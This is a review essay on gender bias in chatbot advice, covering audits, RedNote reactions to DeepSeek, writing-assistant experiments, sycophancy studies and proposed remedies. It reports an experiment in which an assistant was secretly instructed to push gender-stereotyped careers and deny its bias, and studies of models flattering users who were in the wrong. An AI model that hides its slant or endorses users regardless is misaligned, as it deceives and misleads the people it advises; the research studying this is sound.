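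The pattern could also come from the second stage of training, known as tuning. If the people who rate a model's replies like advice that fits traditional roles, the model will learn to produce more of it. A further possibility is sycophancy, in which case the model is repeating its users' own assumptions about women's lives. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Possible source | What it predicts | How to test it |
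|---|---|---|
| Training text | The gap exists before tuning and reflects how the text portrays women and men | Change the text and train the model again |
| Tuning on human approval | The gap appears or grows during tuning | Compare versions from before and after tuning |
| Sycophancy | Women and men who express the same preferences get the same advice | Vary the stated preference and the gender separately |

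Audits record only the finished model's replies, so they can't separate the effects of training text from those of later tuning. The negotiation audit rules out ordinary sycophancy, because its prompts expressed no preferences. Born and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be predicting what a woman would approve of, though they acknowledge their design can't establish this. Their main evidence is that the advice matched people's ideas about breadwinners and caregivers, but training text full of the same ideas would produce the same match.

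The salary gap varied about tenfold between models. Developers probably use much of the same public text, so this variation suggests that their own choices matter too, but the models also differ in size and design.

Born and colleagues mention two other possible sources, the system prompt and sampling. The system prompt contains instructions that a developer or company gives the model before the user writes anything. Sampling picks each word using the probabilities the model calculates. Random sampling by itself would not consistently favour men, but some settings can magnify a small tendency. If a model gives remote work a 55% chance of coming first for women and 45% for men, a setting that always picks the more likely option would put it first for every woman and no man.

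Gallen and Wasserman's experiment suggests a way to tell whether a model imitates human advisers or gives women the advice they want to hear. Female students wanted to hear less about work-life balance than male students did, but professionals raised it with them more often. A model that has learned mainly from the advice people give should also raise the subject more often with women, while one that has learned what women want to hear should raise it less often. Researchers could test this by sending models the students' question about the pros and cons of a career, which would also let them compare the models' replies directly with the professionals'.

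## Do women accept the advice, and does it change what people write or choose?

Women who react to chatbot advice in public mostly welcome it. Comments endorsing the advice in DeepSeek's replies on RedNote outnumbered those rejecting it by three to one. Experiments show that a biased writing assistant can change what people write, and that a model that always takes the user's side can change how people see a quarrel. However, no published study seems to have tested whether gendered advice affects real salary negotiations, degree choices or decisions about marriage.

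### How RedNote users reacted

Zhang and colleagues studied what people wrote when they posted DeepSeek's replies, as well as the comments underneath. Of the 430 posts, 289 (67.2%) were positive about the reply, six (1.4%) were negative, and 135 (31.4%) showed no clear attitude, often because the poster had added little or nothing. Most of the positive posts described the answers as inspiring or "eye-opening". Others valued the comfort, including one from a user who rarely talked to people nearby and had told DeepSeek everything when feeling overwhelmed. A smaller group liked having a detailed plan they could follow step by step.

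Four of the six negative posts criticized DeepSeek's career advice for assuming that women should balance work and family. One of these users compared the answer to workplace discrimination and objected that it expected women to be gentle in every situation. The other two posts complained that DeepSeek advised women in toxic relationships to give their partners space.

The posts are weak evidence of how satisfied DeepSeek's users are overall, because someone who gets a dull or insulting answer is more likely to close the chat than to publish it. The comments are somewhat better evidence, since the commenters did not choose which replies were posted. Zhang and colleagues sorted 3,211 comments on the 139 posts whose advice they analysed. Women wrote at least 72% of these comments and men at least 4%.

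| Stance | Comments | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the advice | 1,581 | 49.2% | The answer almost made the reader cry |
| Neutral | 873 | 27.2% | The commenter only tagged a friend |
| Rejected it | 512 | 16.0% | "This is trash" |
| Negotiated with it | 245 | 7.6% | The advice should be more concrete |

Many endorsements were only a word or an emoji, and 919 of the 1,581 gave no reason. Among those that did, 424 came from people who felt moved, inspired or comforted, about twice as many as the 197 that praised the advice as practical. Another 195 said it captured something true about society. A comment could give more than one reason. One commenter had already followed a similar path, earning a junior certificate at 28 and building up skills from there, but praise for the advice doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

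Advice to redefine one's identity, which questioned what a woman should be, made up only 95 of DeepSeek's 842 pieces of advice but drew about half of the positive comments. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese women widely appreciated the advice on self-optimisation, and some clearly did, particularly the step-by-step plans for careers and money. A few popular posts could account for the large share of praise for identity advice, so it is weak evidence of what RedNote users prefer overall. It does show that commenters were not only praising advice about self-discipline.

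Nearly three-quarters of the comments that rejected the advice were about subverting norms, a category of only seven pieces of advice that suggested stunts, some of them illegal. DeepSeek apparently suggested jumping into the sea in a wedding dress, and a commenter said it was as if the AI were teaching people to kill themselves. Only about 140 comments, roughly 4% of the total, rejected DeepSeek's more ordinary advice.

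Zhang and colleagues interpret the reaction to the stunts as caution about radical rebellion. But readers praised advice to ignore age deadlines and other expectations, so they may have been reacting more to the danger of the stunts than to the rebellion.

Some readers recognized a slant. In 111 comments, they criticized DeepSeek or AI itself, and one wrote that the model had "swallowed all the gender stereotypes from the internet". Others thought it showed too narrow a range of lives for women. When DeepSeek offered niche academic research or art as the alternatives to a civil service career, one reader asked why it had left out programming, data research, investment banking and consulting.

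### Objections about money, time and schooling

Another 190 comments pointed out that the reader might lack what the advice required. Of these, 104 accepted the general idea and 86 rejected it. The 190 comments make up 6% of all comments, but 17% of those that gave a reason or engaged with the details.

One commenter wrote that following DeepSeek's plan would take "an extraordinarily high-energy East Asian woman", and that a more realistic start would be to exercise and get healthier. Another asked how people with only a primary education could realistically follow advice to read more books. A third, responding to a suggestion about building an elite network, asked whether hard work alone could get someone a contact in every department of a top hospital.

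These readers had noticed the gap that Kabeer's framework highlights between a goal and the resources a woman needs to reach it. They could therefore adapt the plan or ignore it, but a reader who misses the gap may conclude that she failed because she was lazy. The comments can't show how often that happens, because a reader who blames herself has little reason to say so in public.

Other commenters wanted the advice to go further. One suggested starting a company and making a few million instead of pursuing the career DeepSeek had proposed. Another wrote that it would already be an achievement if parents raised their daughters the way they raise their sons. A third, worried that rural families would spend money meant for girls on their brothers, asked for a reliable way to sponsor the girls. The last two comments treat women's progress as depending on other people too, which DeepSeek's plans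 seldom did.

Zhang and colleagues worry that a chatbot's confident, well-organized answers may discourage women from disagreeing and crowd out their own stories. In many posts, DeepSeek's reply was the longest text on the screen. Almost a quarter of the comments still rejected or modified the advice, so people still debated it. The study had no posts with advice written by another woman, so it cannot show whether readers argue more with such advice.

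### What women gained from talking to a chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot can help women challenge what others expect of them comes from the companion interviews, in which Zhang and colleagues spoke to 20 women in their 20s to 40s who had posted chatbot conversations about gendered experiences on RedNote. The women had mostly used DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Doubao, another Chinese chatbot. Many normally posted about everyday life, and these conversations were often the only gendered experiences they had shared publicly.

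Chatbots helped some of the women put their feelings into words. One said she had felt bad at the time but had not known how to understand the feeling, let alone describe it. Women typed fragments while still upset, and the chatbot arranged the fragments into an account other people could follow. Another woman said she probably wouldn't have posted about her family without AI, because she didn't think she could express her feelings well enough.

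Chatbots also helped women feel entitled to their reactions. Many had first wondered whether they were "too sensitive". One was furious whenever her mother played the victim, but feared that nobody would understand such anger at her own mother. DeepSeek told a woman with burnout that her thoughts were not "fragile" but an "internal alarm". This treats distress as a sign that something may be wrong with her situation, unlike the reply that recommended mindfulness apps and playlists for anxiety. A woman who was ashamed of an online relationship said that Doubao's acceptance gave her the courage to talk to other people about it, so in her case the chatbot led to human support rather than replacing it.

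Some women used a chatbot's authority to protect themselves from hostile readers. One posted about a sexual assault by a classmate and included screenshots in which Doubao's replies clearly described what he had done as sexual assault. She hoped more people would take her side if they saw that the AI had. Another was less afraid of criticism when she posted an AI's words, because she doubted her critics knew more than it did.

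Citing a chatbot's agreement to support an account of assault has drawbacks. The chatbot is given only one person's account, so its agreement adds no evidence about what happened, even when its definition of assault is correct. Also, if people believe a woman only after a chatbot supports her, they still aren't taking her at her word.

The interviews cannot show how common these benefits are, because Zhang and colleagues recruited only women who had already posted a conversation. They would have missed anyone whose chatbot dismissed her complaint, or who found the chatbot helpful but kept the conversation private. The women were also describing their experiences from memory. The researchers did not analyse the full conversations or compare the three chatbots, so it is unclear what in the replies helped. Most of the examples involved making sense of an experience, while the advice that Zhang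 and colleagues criticized in their other study answered requests for a plan.

The researchers also fear that chatbots could impose a form of "emotional discipline". Several of the women noticed that the models' rational tone suited RedNote, where users favour calm and positive posts. If a chatbot turns every complaint into a balanced lesson, women may find it easier to speak up but harder to express anger, which has often been important to feminist protest.

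### Career plans written with a biased assistant

A laboratory experiment offers more direct evidence that a model's bias can end up in people's own writing. *Contaminated Collaboration* randomly assigned 123 university students, most of them close to graduating, to work alone, with a neutral assistant or with a deliberately biased one. Each student wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate.

Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. One graduate had won a hackathon with an app for stock prices, spent three months helping rural women gain confidence in English, organized a pitch competition and run weekly well-being sessions for other students. Each biography contained two agentic experiences and two communal ones, so a writer could emphasize either side. The students had to name the most suitable career and describe the graduate's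 strengths, preferred way of working and likely challenges.

Both assistants ran on Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. One set told the model to suggest careers based on experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes. The other told it that men are "naturally driven, ambitious, and suited to leadership" and that women are naturally warm and supportive. It also told the model to recommend stereotypical jobs and to deny being biased if asked.

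The researchers measured the wording with a program that labels each sentence as agentic or communal. A plan's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic. The agency gap is the average score of plans for men minus the average score of plans for women:

gap = average agency score for men − average agency score for women

They also calculated a stereotype-congruence rate, the share of plans that recommended a job dominated by the graduate's own gender. A job counted as dominated by one gender if that gender made up more than 60% of its US workforce. A plan for a woman therefore matched the stereotype if it recommended teaching, but not if it recommended engineering or a job with a more even gender balance.

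| Assistant | Agency score, plans for men | Agency score, plans for women | Agency gap | Stereotype-congruence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.450 |
| Neutral | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.390 |
| Biased | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 0.714 |

In a plan of 20 sentences, students with the biased assistant wrote about 14 agentic sentences for a man and 10 for a woman. Students without AI wrote about 15 for a man and 13 for a woman. The biased assistant widened the gap by making the writing about women less agentic. Scores for women differed significantly between the three groups, but scores for men did not.

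The smaller gap with the neutral assistant came mostly from plans for men, which were less agentic than those written without AI. Plans for women were about as agentic as they were without AI. These changes were not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a neutral assistant reduces the gap students would produce by themselves.

The choice of job changed too. With the biased assistant, 30 of 42 plans (71%) recommended a stereotypical job, compared with 16 of 41 (39%) with the neutral one. This makes a stereotypical recommendation slightly less than twice as likely. *Contaminated Collaboration* describes it as nearly four times as likely, but that is the ratio of the odds. The difference was largest for women, 70% of whom received a job dominated by women with the biased assistant, compared with 15% with the neutral one. Among men, 74% received a job dominated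 by men with the biased assistant, compared with 62% with the neutral one.

The congruence rate is a rough measure. If every plan recommended engineering and went to equal numbers of women and men, half would match the stereotype, even though both sexes received the same advice. Some job labels are also odd. The researchers put "politician" in the same category as managers of social services, so a plan that encouraged a woman to enter politics counted as stereotypical.

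The students did not appear to notice the bias. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their choice of career at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the neutral group's 3.71. Nobody in either group answered yes to an optional question about whether anything about the suggestions had seemed unusual. Each student saw only one biography, so, like someone who asks a chatbot for career advice, they could not compare the plan for a woman with the plan for an otherwise identical man.

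### What the experiment says about ordinary advice

The bias in this experiment was extreme and came from explicit instructions. When the biased model wrote plans by itself, 93.5% of its plans for women recommended a job dominated by women. The neutral model also had instructions about gender, so no group used an ordinary assistant. The experiment shows that a strongly biased assistant can influence a writer, but it does not estimate how much the weaker biases of everyday chatbots influence writers.

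It also measured the text of the plans, not the students' beliefs. Students could ask the assistant for a complete draft and edit it, so the model may have written some of the agentic and communal sentences. The gap in the students' plans was about 70% as large as the gap in the plans the biased model wrote alone (0.242 against 0.343). This suggests students rewrote or diluted some of the bias but left most of it in.

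The students planned a stranger's career from a biography of a few sentences. A woman planning her own career knows what she enjoys and is good at, and may reject a suggestion that doesn't fit. She might also care more about the result and ask more questions. The findings apply more directly to people who write about others, such as a teacher using AI to draft a reference or a careers adviser using it to prepare for a meeting.

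The sample was small, with about 20 plans for each combination of assistant and gender. Men made up 72% of the students, although the gap with the biased assistant was just as clear among the men alone. The researchers could not test whether women resist the bias more than men do. They estimate that they would have needed about 63 plans for each gender in each group to reliably detect a medium-sized gap, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the neutral assistant.

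Earlier research is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a 2023 experiment on peer review in German in which Wambsganss and colleagues found no gender bias in students' writing, but the assistant had shown no measurable bias to pass on. It also cites Baumler and Daumé (2026), who found that stereotypes persisted in stories people wrote with a model even when the model suggested words that contradicted those stereotypes. Writers also bring their own assumptions, and the students in *Contaminated Collaboration* produced a gap of 0.117 without AI.

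### Influence without acceptance

An AI assistant's suggestions may influence people even when they ignore them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on social issues. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured one side. For example, if someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant might suggest saying that it should be illegal in America on constitutional grounds.

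Participants then rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who hadn't. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

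The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The result surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

The issues that the news reports name, such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, are not about gender. People may have firmer views on whether mothers should work full time, or views that depend more on their own families. The assistant in the experiments also argued for a position, whereas a list of things to negotiate only ranks them. But the experiments weaken the common defence that adults can ignore biased advice. A woman could reject a chatbot's plan to work part-time and still become a little more convinced that part-time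 work suits mothers.

### When a model takes the user's side

The validation that women valued in the interviews can also mislead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also approved of the user's behaviour in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

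Three experiments with 2,405 US participants, slightly more than half of them women, compared replies that endorsed the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight turns. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

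Participants' letters to the other person in the conflict also differed. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the letters were still part of an experiment.

The comparison had no neutral group, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the 25-point gap comes from endorsement discouraging apologies and how much from criticism encouraging them.

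An apology isn't always the right outcome for women. A woman who has criticized her sister unfairly may need to hear that she was wrong, but one whose family taught her to apologize whenever anyone is upset may need to hear that she did nothing wrong this time. The women in the RedNote interviews often described the second situation. A model that affirms nearly everyone will help them, but it can't tell the two situations apart. It might also affirm a woman's belief that her exhaustion proves she is a bad mother, and give her better ways to try harder.

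Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes the praise on RedNote harder to interpret, since people may like a reply because it is good advice or because it makes them feel understood. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but not its effect on how they judged themselves. Replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and some of the women interviewed saw AI that way.

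Longer use may have wider effects. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites research that found repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives.

### From advice to action

People say they act on advice from chatbots. The closest evidence is a randomized trial with 2,302 UK residents, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

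So did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had no instructions to give advice. Some people may say yes out of politeness, or count something they would have done anyway. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore a more cautious estimate of the effect of a conversation about a personal problem.

People followed advice on careers less often (64.8%) than advice on relationships (70.5%) or health (73.0%). Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

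Participants were slightly more likely to say they followed GPT-4o's advice when it had access to their demographic information and questionnaire answers (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without access). The details that make a reply feel relevant can also reveal that the user is a woman, which could make the advice more gendered. The trial can't show whether this happened because it did not test whether women and men in the same position received different advice.

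Born and colleagues' four models recommended salaries that were, on average, $5,820 lower for women than for men. If 64.8% of women and men asked for the recommended figure, and the rest asked for the same amount regardless of gender, we can roughly estimate that women would ask for about $3,800 less on average. But when people say they followed some career advice, that doesn't mean they would ask an employer for the exact salary a model recommended. Job adverts, conversations with friends and a candidate's confidence also affect the request.

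Other kinds of information have changed real decisions. In the Swiss field experiment, for example, some mothers worked longer hours after learning what part-time work would cost them. A chatbot that left out these costs, or mentioned them only to men, could plausibly influence decisions too.

Testing this would require following people after the conversation. Researchers could recruit women and men who are about to negotiate a job offer, give them all the same chatbot, and tell it the user's gender in a random half of cases. They would record what each person asked for, in what order, and what the employer agreed to. The same design would work for school students choosing a degree, with their applications as the outcome. Decisions about marriage and children would be much harder to study, because they unfold over years and people rarely base them on one conversation.

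## What would make the advice less bound to gender norms?

The most promising change is for models to ask users what they want, and to give women and men the same information about pay and trade-offs. This judgement is based on how the advice goes wrong, because researchers have tested very few remedies. Born and colleagues tested none in their negotiation audit, and they call intervention the most consequential direction for future work. Some experimental evidence suggests that telling a model not to stereotype can make its advice equal but still leave it narrow.

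### Telling the model to ignore gender

In the student-writing experiment, the researchers instructed the neutral assistant to avoid gender stereotypes. Before any students took part, they had it write 800 career plans, half for women and half for men. The wording was almost equally agentic for both, with a gap of 0.019, compared with 0.343 for the biased assistant.

The plans also recommended similar kinds of jobs for women and men, but most of those jobs were male-dominated. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, 270 of the 400 plans for each gender (67.5%) recommended a job with a workforce more than 60% male. Only 11 plans for women and three for men recommended a female-dominated job. Yet every biography contained as much communal experience, such as tutoring first-year students or counselling new ones, as agentic experience. A graduate who enjoyed that communal work would seldom have been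 pointed towards teaching or social work. When students wrote plans with this assistant, 62% of those for men and 60% of those for women recommended a male-dominated job.

Steering women toward male-dominated jobs would help some of them, since many of those jobs pay well. But the advice would still be based on the norm that the careers men usually choose are the sensible ones for everybody. It also wouldn't help a man who would make a good social worker.

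The experiment can't show how much effect the instructions had, because the researchers did not test the same model without them. The students' own plans don't show this either, because the smaller gap in wording with the neutral assistant could be due to chance.

A stricter approach would remove names and pronouns before the request reaches the model, but this would not always hide the user's gender. Dunivin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 400 angry reviews of doctors, half by women and half by men, excluding any that contained words such as "wife" or "husband". When told to consider emotion and style, the model guessed the writer's gender correctly 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Months of conversation would probably reveal much more than a single review. Removing gender labels would also leave differences in what people ask. In the investment study by Choukhmane and colleagues,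 the label accounted for only about a third of the gap in recommended risk.

Developers can also change the training, for example by adding copies of training texts with the genders swapped or by rewarding replies that people judge to be fair. Dunivin and colleagues report that such methods have improved results on specific tests. But they also cite prominent evaluations in which training on human feedback made models less toxic while barely changing their scores for bias about identity.

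Advice that ignores gender can also leave out information a woman needs. If she asks why a man in the same job earns more, a good adviser should mention pay discrimination and how to challenge it. If she is pregnant and her manager has started giving her worse shifts, she needs to know her legal rights. Dunivin and colleagues give the example of a parent who suspects their child has ADHD or autism. Teachers and clinicians interpret the same behaviour differently in girls and boys, so a model that ignores the child's gender may repeat their failure to recognize the condition.

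### Asking before advising

If Emily tells the model what she wants from a job, its advice should depend less on guesses based on her name. Before ranking anything, it could prompt her to say which terms matter most to her and whether she would accept less pay for any of them. Matthew should get the same questions, because asking only women about flexible hours has the same slant as the advice the questions are meant to replace.

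DeepThink-R1, one of the chatbots that Dunivin and colleagues interviewed, similarly suggested that a model could ask, before giving a recipe, whether to avoid any ingredients for religious, ethical or allergy reasons. The user can then mention a restriction, and the model doesn't have to infer her religion.

Asking helps only if the model uses the answer, and some small models kept suggesting social policy to women who had described a strong engineering background. People also can't mention problems they don't know about, such as unequal pay when a woman doesn't know that her colleagues earn more. Preferences can change when people learn what they cost, as in the Dutch pension experiments, so a question about flexibility should come with an estimate of the pay she might lose.

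Asking for personal details also puts women's privacy at risk. Zhang and colleagues do not want models to ask women for sensitive details such as their caring duties or financial difficulties. A chatbot may store the answers and use them months later in advice on another subject. When listing things to negotiate, a model can ask how much someone values leaving work at five instead of whether she has children. The answer reveals less about her and is more useful for the list.

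### Saying what a plan assumes

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model state what its advice depends on, such as a steady income or help from family, so that the reader can judge whether the plan suits her without disclosing her circumstances. DeepSeek's promotion plan could have mentioned that studying for certificates takes time and money, and that promotion depends on a vacancy and a fair decision. A woman who wasn't promoted would then have an explanation other than her own laziness.

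They also want models to offer several possible life paths instead of a single best one. For a mother returning to work, these might include full-time work with a nursery place, part-time work with an estimate of the pension she would lose, or her partner cutting his hours. The third may not suit her family, but leaving it out treats childcare as her responsibility.

Their third proposal is that a model reveal the values behind its advice. A reply could state that the advice treats career success as the main goal and assumes that the reader's own habits are what should change. The model might need special instructions to do this, and the app could draw the reader's attention to the assumptions.

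Zhang and colleagues did not build or test any of these designs. The third may not work, because warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence on people's opinions in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. A sentence about values at the end of a long reply might be just as ineffective. Offering alternatives may work better, since it gives the reader something else to choose, but that needs testing too.

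Other proposals concern what happens after the model replies. On a platform such as RedNote, a posting tool could prompt a woman to comment on or revise the chatbot's answer before sharing it, so that the longer text doesn't obscure her own experience. Zhang and colleagues also suggest chatbots that join discussions to point out similar stories, present different feminist views and invite disagreement. These ideas would leave DeepSeek's advice unchanged but make it easier for readers to question it.

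### Deciding when gender matters

Dunivin and colleagues propose "bias negotiation", in which the model decides case by case whether gender is relevant. It considers whom the advice affects, who holds power over whom, and how good the evidence about the group is, then compares the harm of ignoring gender with the harm of bringing it up. For most tasks, such as recommending a museum or writing code, it should quickly conclude that gender doesn't matter.

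The proposal lists eight moves that a model can combine in any order. The table shows them applied to a woman with a job offer who asks whether to tell the employer she is pregnant.

| Move | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Ask | Find out which country she lives in and whether she has signed a contract |
| Set identity aside | Recommend the same salary as for anyone else with her record |
| Express uncertainty | Explain that employers vary and that averages can't predict how this one will react |
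| Add context | Mention that some employers penalize pregnant candidates and that the law may protect her |
| Weigh values | Compare the benefits of being open now with the risk to the offer |
| Refer elsewhere | Suggest a union or an employment lawyer if the employer withdraws the offer |
| Revise | Change the advice if she replies that the employer already knows |
| Refuse | Decline to help if an employer asks how to screen out pregnant candidates |

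This is more flexible than a rule to ignore gender, but harder to check. A model that determines when gender is relevant could treat it as relevant to Emily's salary. The chatbots in the interviews already did some of these things in November 2024, but inconsistently. Dunivin and colleagues have not tested whether a model that follows the full policy gives better advice.

In the test they describe, researchers would randomly assign users to an ordinary assistant or to one trained or instructed to follow the policy. They would record whether the assistant asked for missing information, whether it changed its advice when a user corrected it, and whether users were better off. Without checking for changed advice, a model could pass by asking polite questions and then giving the same advice as before.

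### One salary question, three replies

Suppose Emily, a marketing manager, asks what salary to request and what else to negotiate. Adverts for similar jobs offer $120,000 to $150,000. A model would suggest $145,000 to Matthew, who has the same record. It would suggest $139,180 to Emily if the gap between them matched the average in the negotiation audit.

A gender-blind reply gives Emily and Matthew the same figure, but that figure could be $145,000, $139,180 or something in between. At the lower figure, Emily gains nothing and Matthew loses $5,820. Both also get the same list of other terms, perhaps a bonus, stock options and a better job title. If Emily most wants to work from home two days a week, that isn't on the list, so she has to think of it herself.

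A preference-asking reply starts with a question about what Emily wants. The model then suggests $145,000 and puts remote work second on her list. It adds that accepting $5,000 less pay in exchange for the two remote days would cost her about $57,000 over ten years, assuming annual raises of 3%. Emily may decide this is worth it. If Matthew gives the same answer, he gets the same list and the same calculation.

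A reply that names the constraints also suggests $145,000 but explains that holding out for it is easier with a second offer or a few months' savings. If she has neither, she can still ask for it, but should decide beforehand on the lowest offer she would accept. The reply might add that some employers react badly when women push hard, so showing them the advertised salaries could help.

Only that last piece of advice depends on her gender, and it changes how she asks without lowering the amount. It could still discourage her, just as in Gallen and Wasserman's experiment the passage about long hours discouraged women from going into consulting. So Matthew should also get any warnings about the job itself, and a warning about bias should come with something she can do about it.

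The three approaches work best together. The model would give everyone the same salary figure, ask about priorities before ranking the other terms, and mention the conditions that could make the plan fail. The main drawback is a longer conversation, which may annoy someone who only wanted a number.

### Testing priorities as well as pay

A developer who checked only salaries could close the salary gap and still have a model that directs women to parental leave and men to stock options. Born and colleagues therefore argue that tests of any remedy must also cover what the model tells people to negotiate. These tests could follow their method, which asks the model for open-ended advice and then has it rank a fixed list.

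Researchers could do the same for life goals by sending a model questions such as "What should I aim for in the next ten years?" from women and men whose details are otherwise identical. They would list the goals in the replies, then have the model rank goals such as promotion, marriage, children, savings, friendship and public office. Because a fixed list can't show what the model leaves out when it answers freely, coders would also mark the resources, actions and obstacles in the open-ended replies, as Zhang and colleagues did for DeepSeek.

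Two additions would make the audit more useful for judging remedies. First, the user would state a preference in some prompts, such as wanting the highest possible pay. If women and men with the same stated preference still got different advice, asking users about their preferences before advising them would not be enough. Second, the results should include how often each goal appears, as well as the difference between the sexes. The neutral model in *Contaminated Collaboration* recommended male-dominated jobs equally often to women and men, so it would pass a test that looked only for differences in those recommendations.

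Such tests need not be large. With n replies for each gender, the smallest gap that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The smallest salary gap in the negotiation audit (Cohen's d = 0.14) would take about 800 replies per gender to detect, and the largest (d = 0.56) only about 50. A developer could easily collect that many replies before each release. Hand-coding the open-ended replies would take much longer, and coders may disagree about whether a reply acknowledges a barrier.

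### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version stated that the assistant "should treat all demographics equally, but can celebrate or discuss differences". On a plain reading, that rules out a lower salary figure for Emily but allows a model to mention pay discrimination. It also called for concrete, actionable advice and for questions that help tailor a reply to the user's goals. The emphasis on action may lead models to favour steps the user can take, although the Spec also allowed the assistant to acknowledge challenges.

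OpenAI has since published a revised version of the document, on October 29, 2026. It is organized around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Kabeer's definition of agency. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The sentence about treating demographics equally appeared alongside advice on warmth and tone, so it is safest to read it as a record of the 2025 policy.

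According to Newsroom America, the update adds a subsection on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. Remembering that a woman wants to become a director should improve her career advice, but a model that remembers she mentioned a husband might wrongly infer that she wants shorter hours. The update also makes following relevant social norms the default, which is sensible for office etiquette but awkward when the norm is that mothers do the childcare.

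These are goals, and the models may not meet them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was among the four models in the negotiation audit that recommended lower salaries to women. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Career advice to a woman who has revealed only her name is one such case.

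### Would this just impose other values?

A critic could object that a model designed to free women from gender norms would be promoting feminism, which many of its users reject. If a woman wants to marry young and stay at home with her children, a chatbot that kept suggesting a career she hadn't asked about would be treating her choice as a mistake.

The objection is strong against models that promote particular goals. Born and colleagues point out that personalization could also narrow gaps if developers designed a system to counteract stereotypical priorities. But a model that put stock options first for every woman would again ignore what the individual wants. Corrections can also go too far. This may have happened when Megalokonomou and colleagues told advisers that men were more confident, and the gap in advice reversed.

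Giving women and men the same salary figures, asking about their priorities and informing them about costs all leave the goal to the user. A woman who wants to stay at home would get help with that plan, including how to protect her pension and keep some savings in her own name. A good adviser would tell the same things to a man who planned to give up paid work.

These remedies also rest on values, because they assume that women and men deserve equal treatment and that people should know their options before choosing. Some users believe that a wife should follow her husband's decisions, and may dislike a reply that treats the choice as hers. But current advice reflects values too, and DeepSeek's plans, for example, often assumed that women would marry and that discipline leads to success. Dunivin and colleagues argue that there is no neutral default, and that nobody can judge whether a model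 handles identity well without first stating which values it should serve.

Who chooses those values also matters. Dunivin and colleagues cite research showing that models already lean towards the values of rich Western democracies, and they warn against one culture's worldview crowding out others. A developer in California could easily write a description of the good life for women that makes little sense in rural China. Zhang and colleagues favour small, everyday steps partly because open confrontation is often less workable where speech is tightly controlled. Women who follow advice to defy their family or employer can face risks that the developer does not.

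Publishing the rules gives users a chance to object to them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI hopes that more people will be able to understand AI and help shape it. The 2025 Spec also made as many instructions as possible easy for users to override, partly to avoid paternalism. That protects a woman who knows what she wants and says so. The default advice still has to be fair, though, because a woman can't override an assumption she doesn't know the model has made about her.
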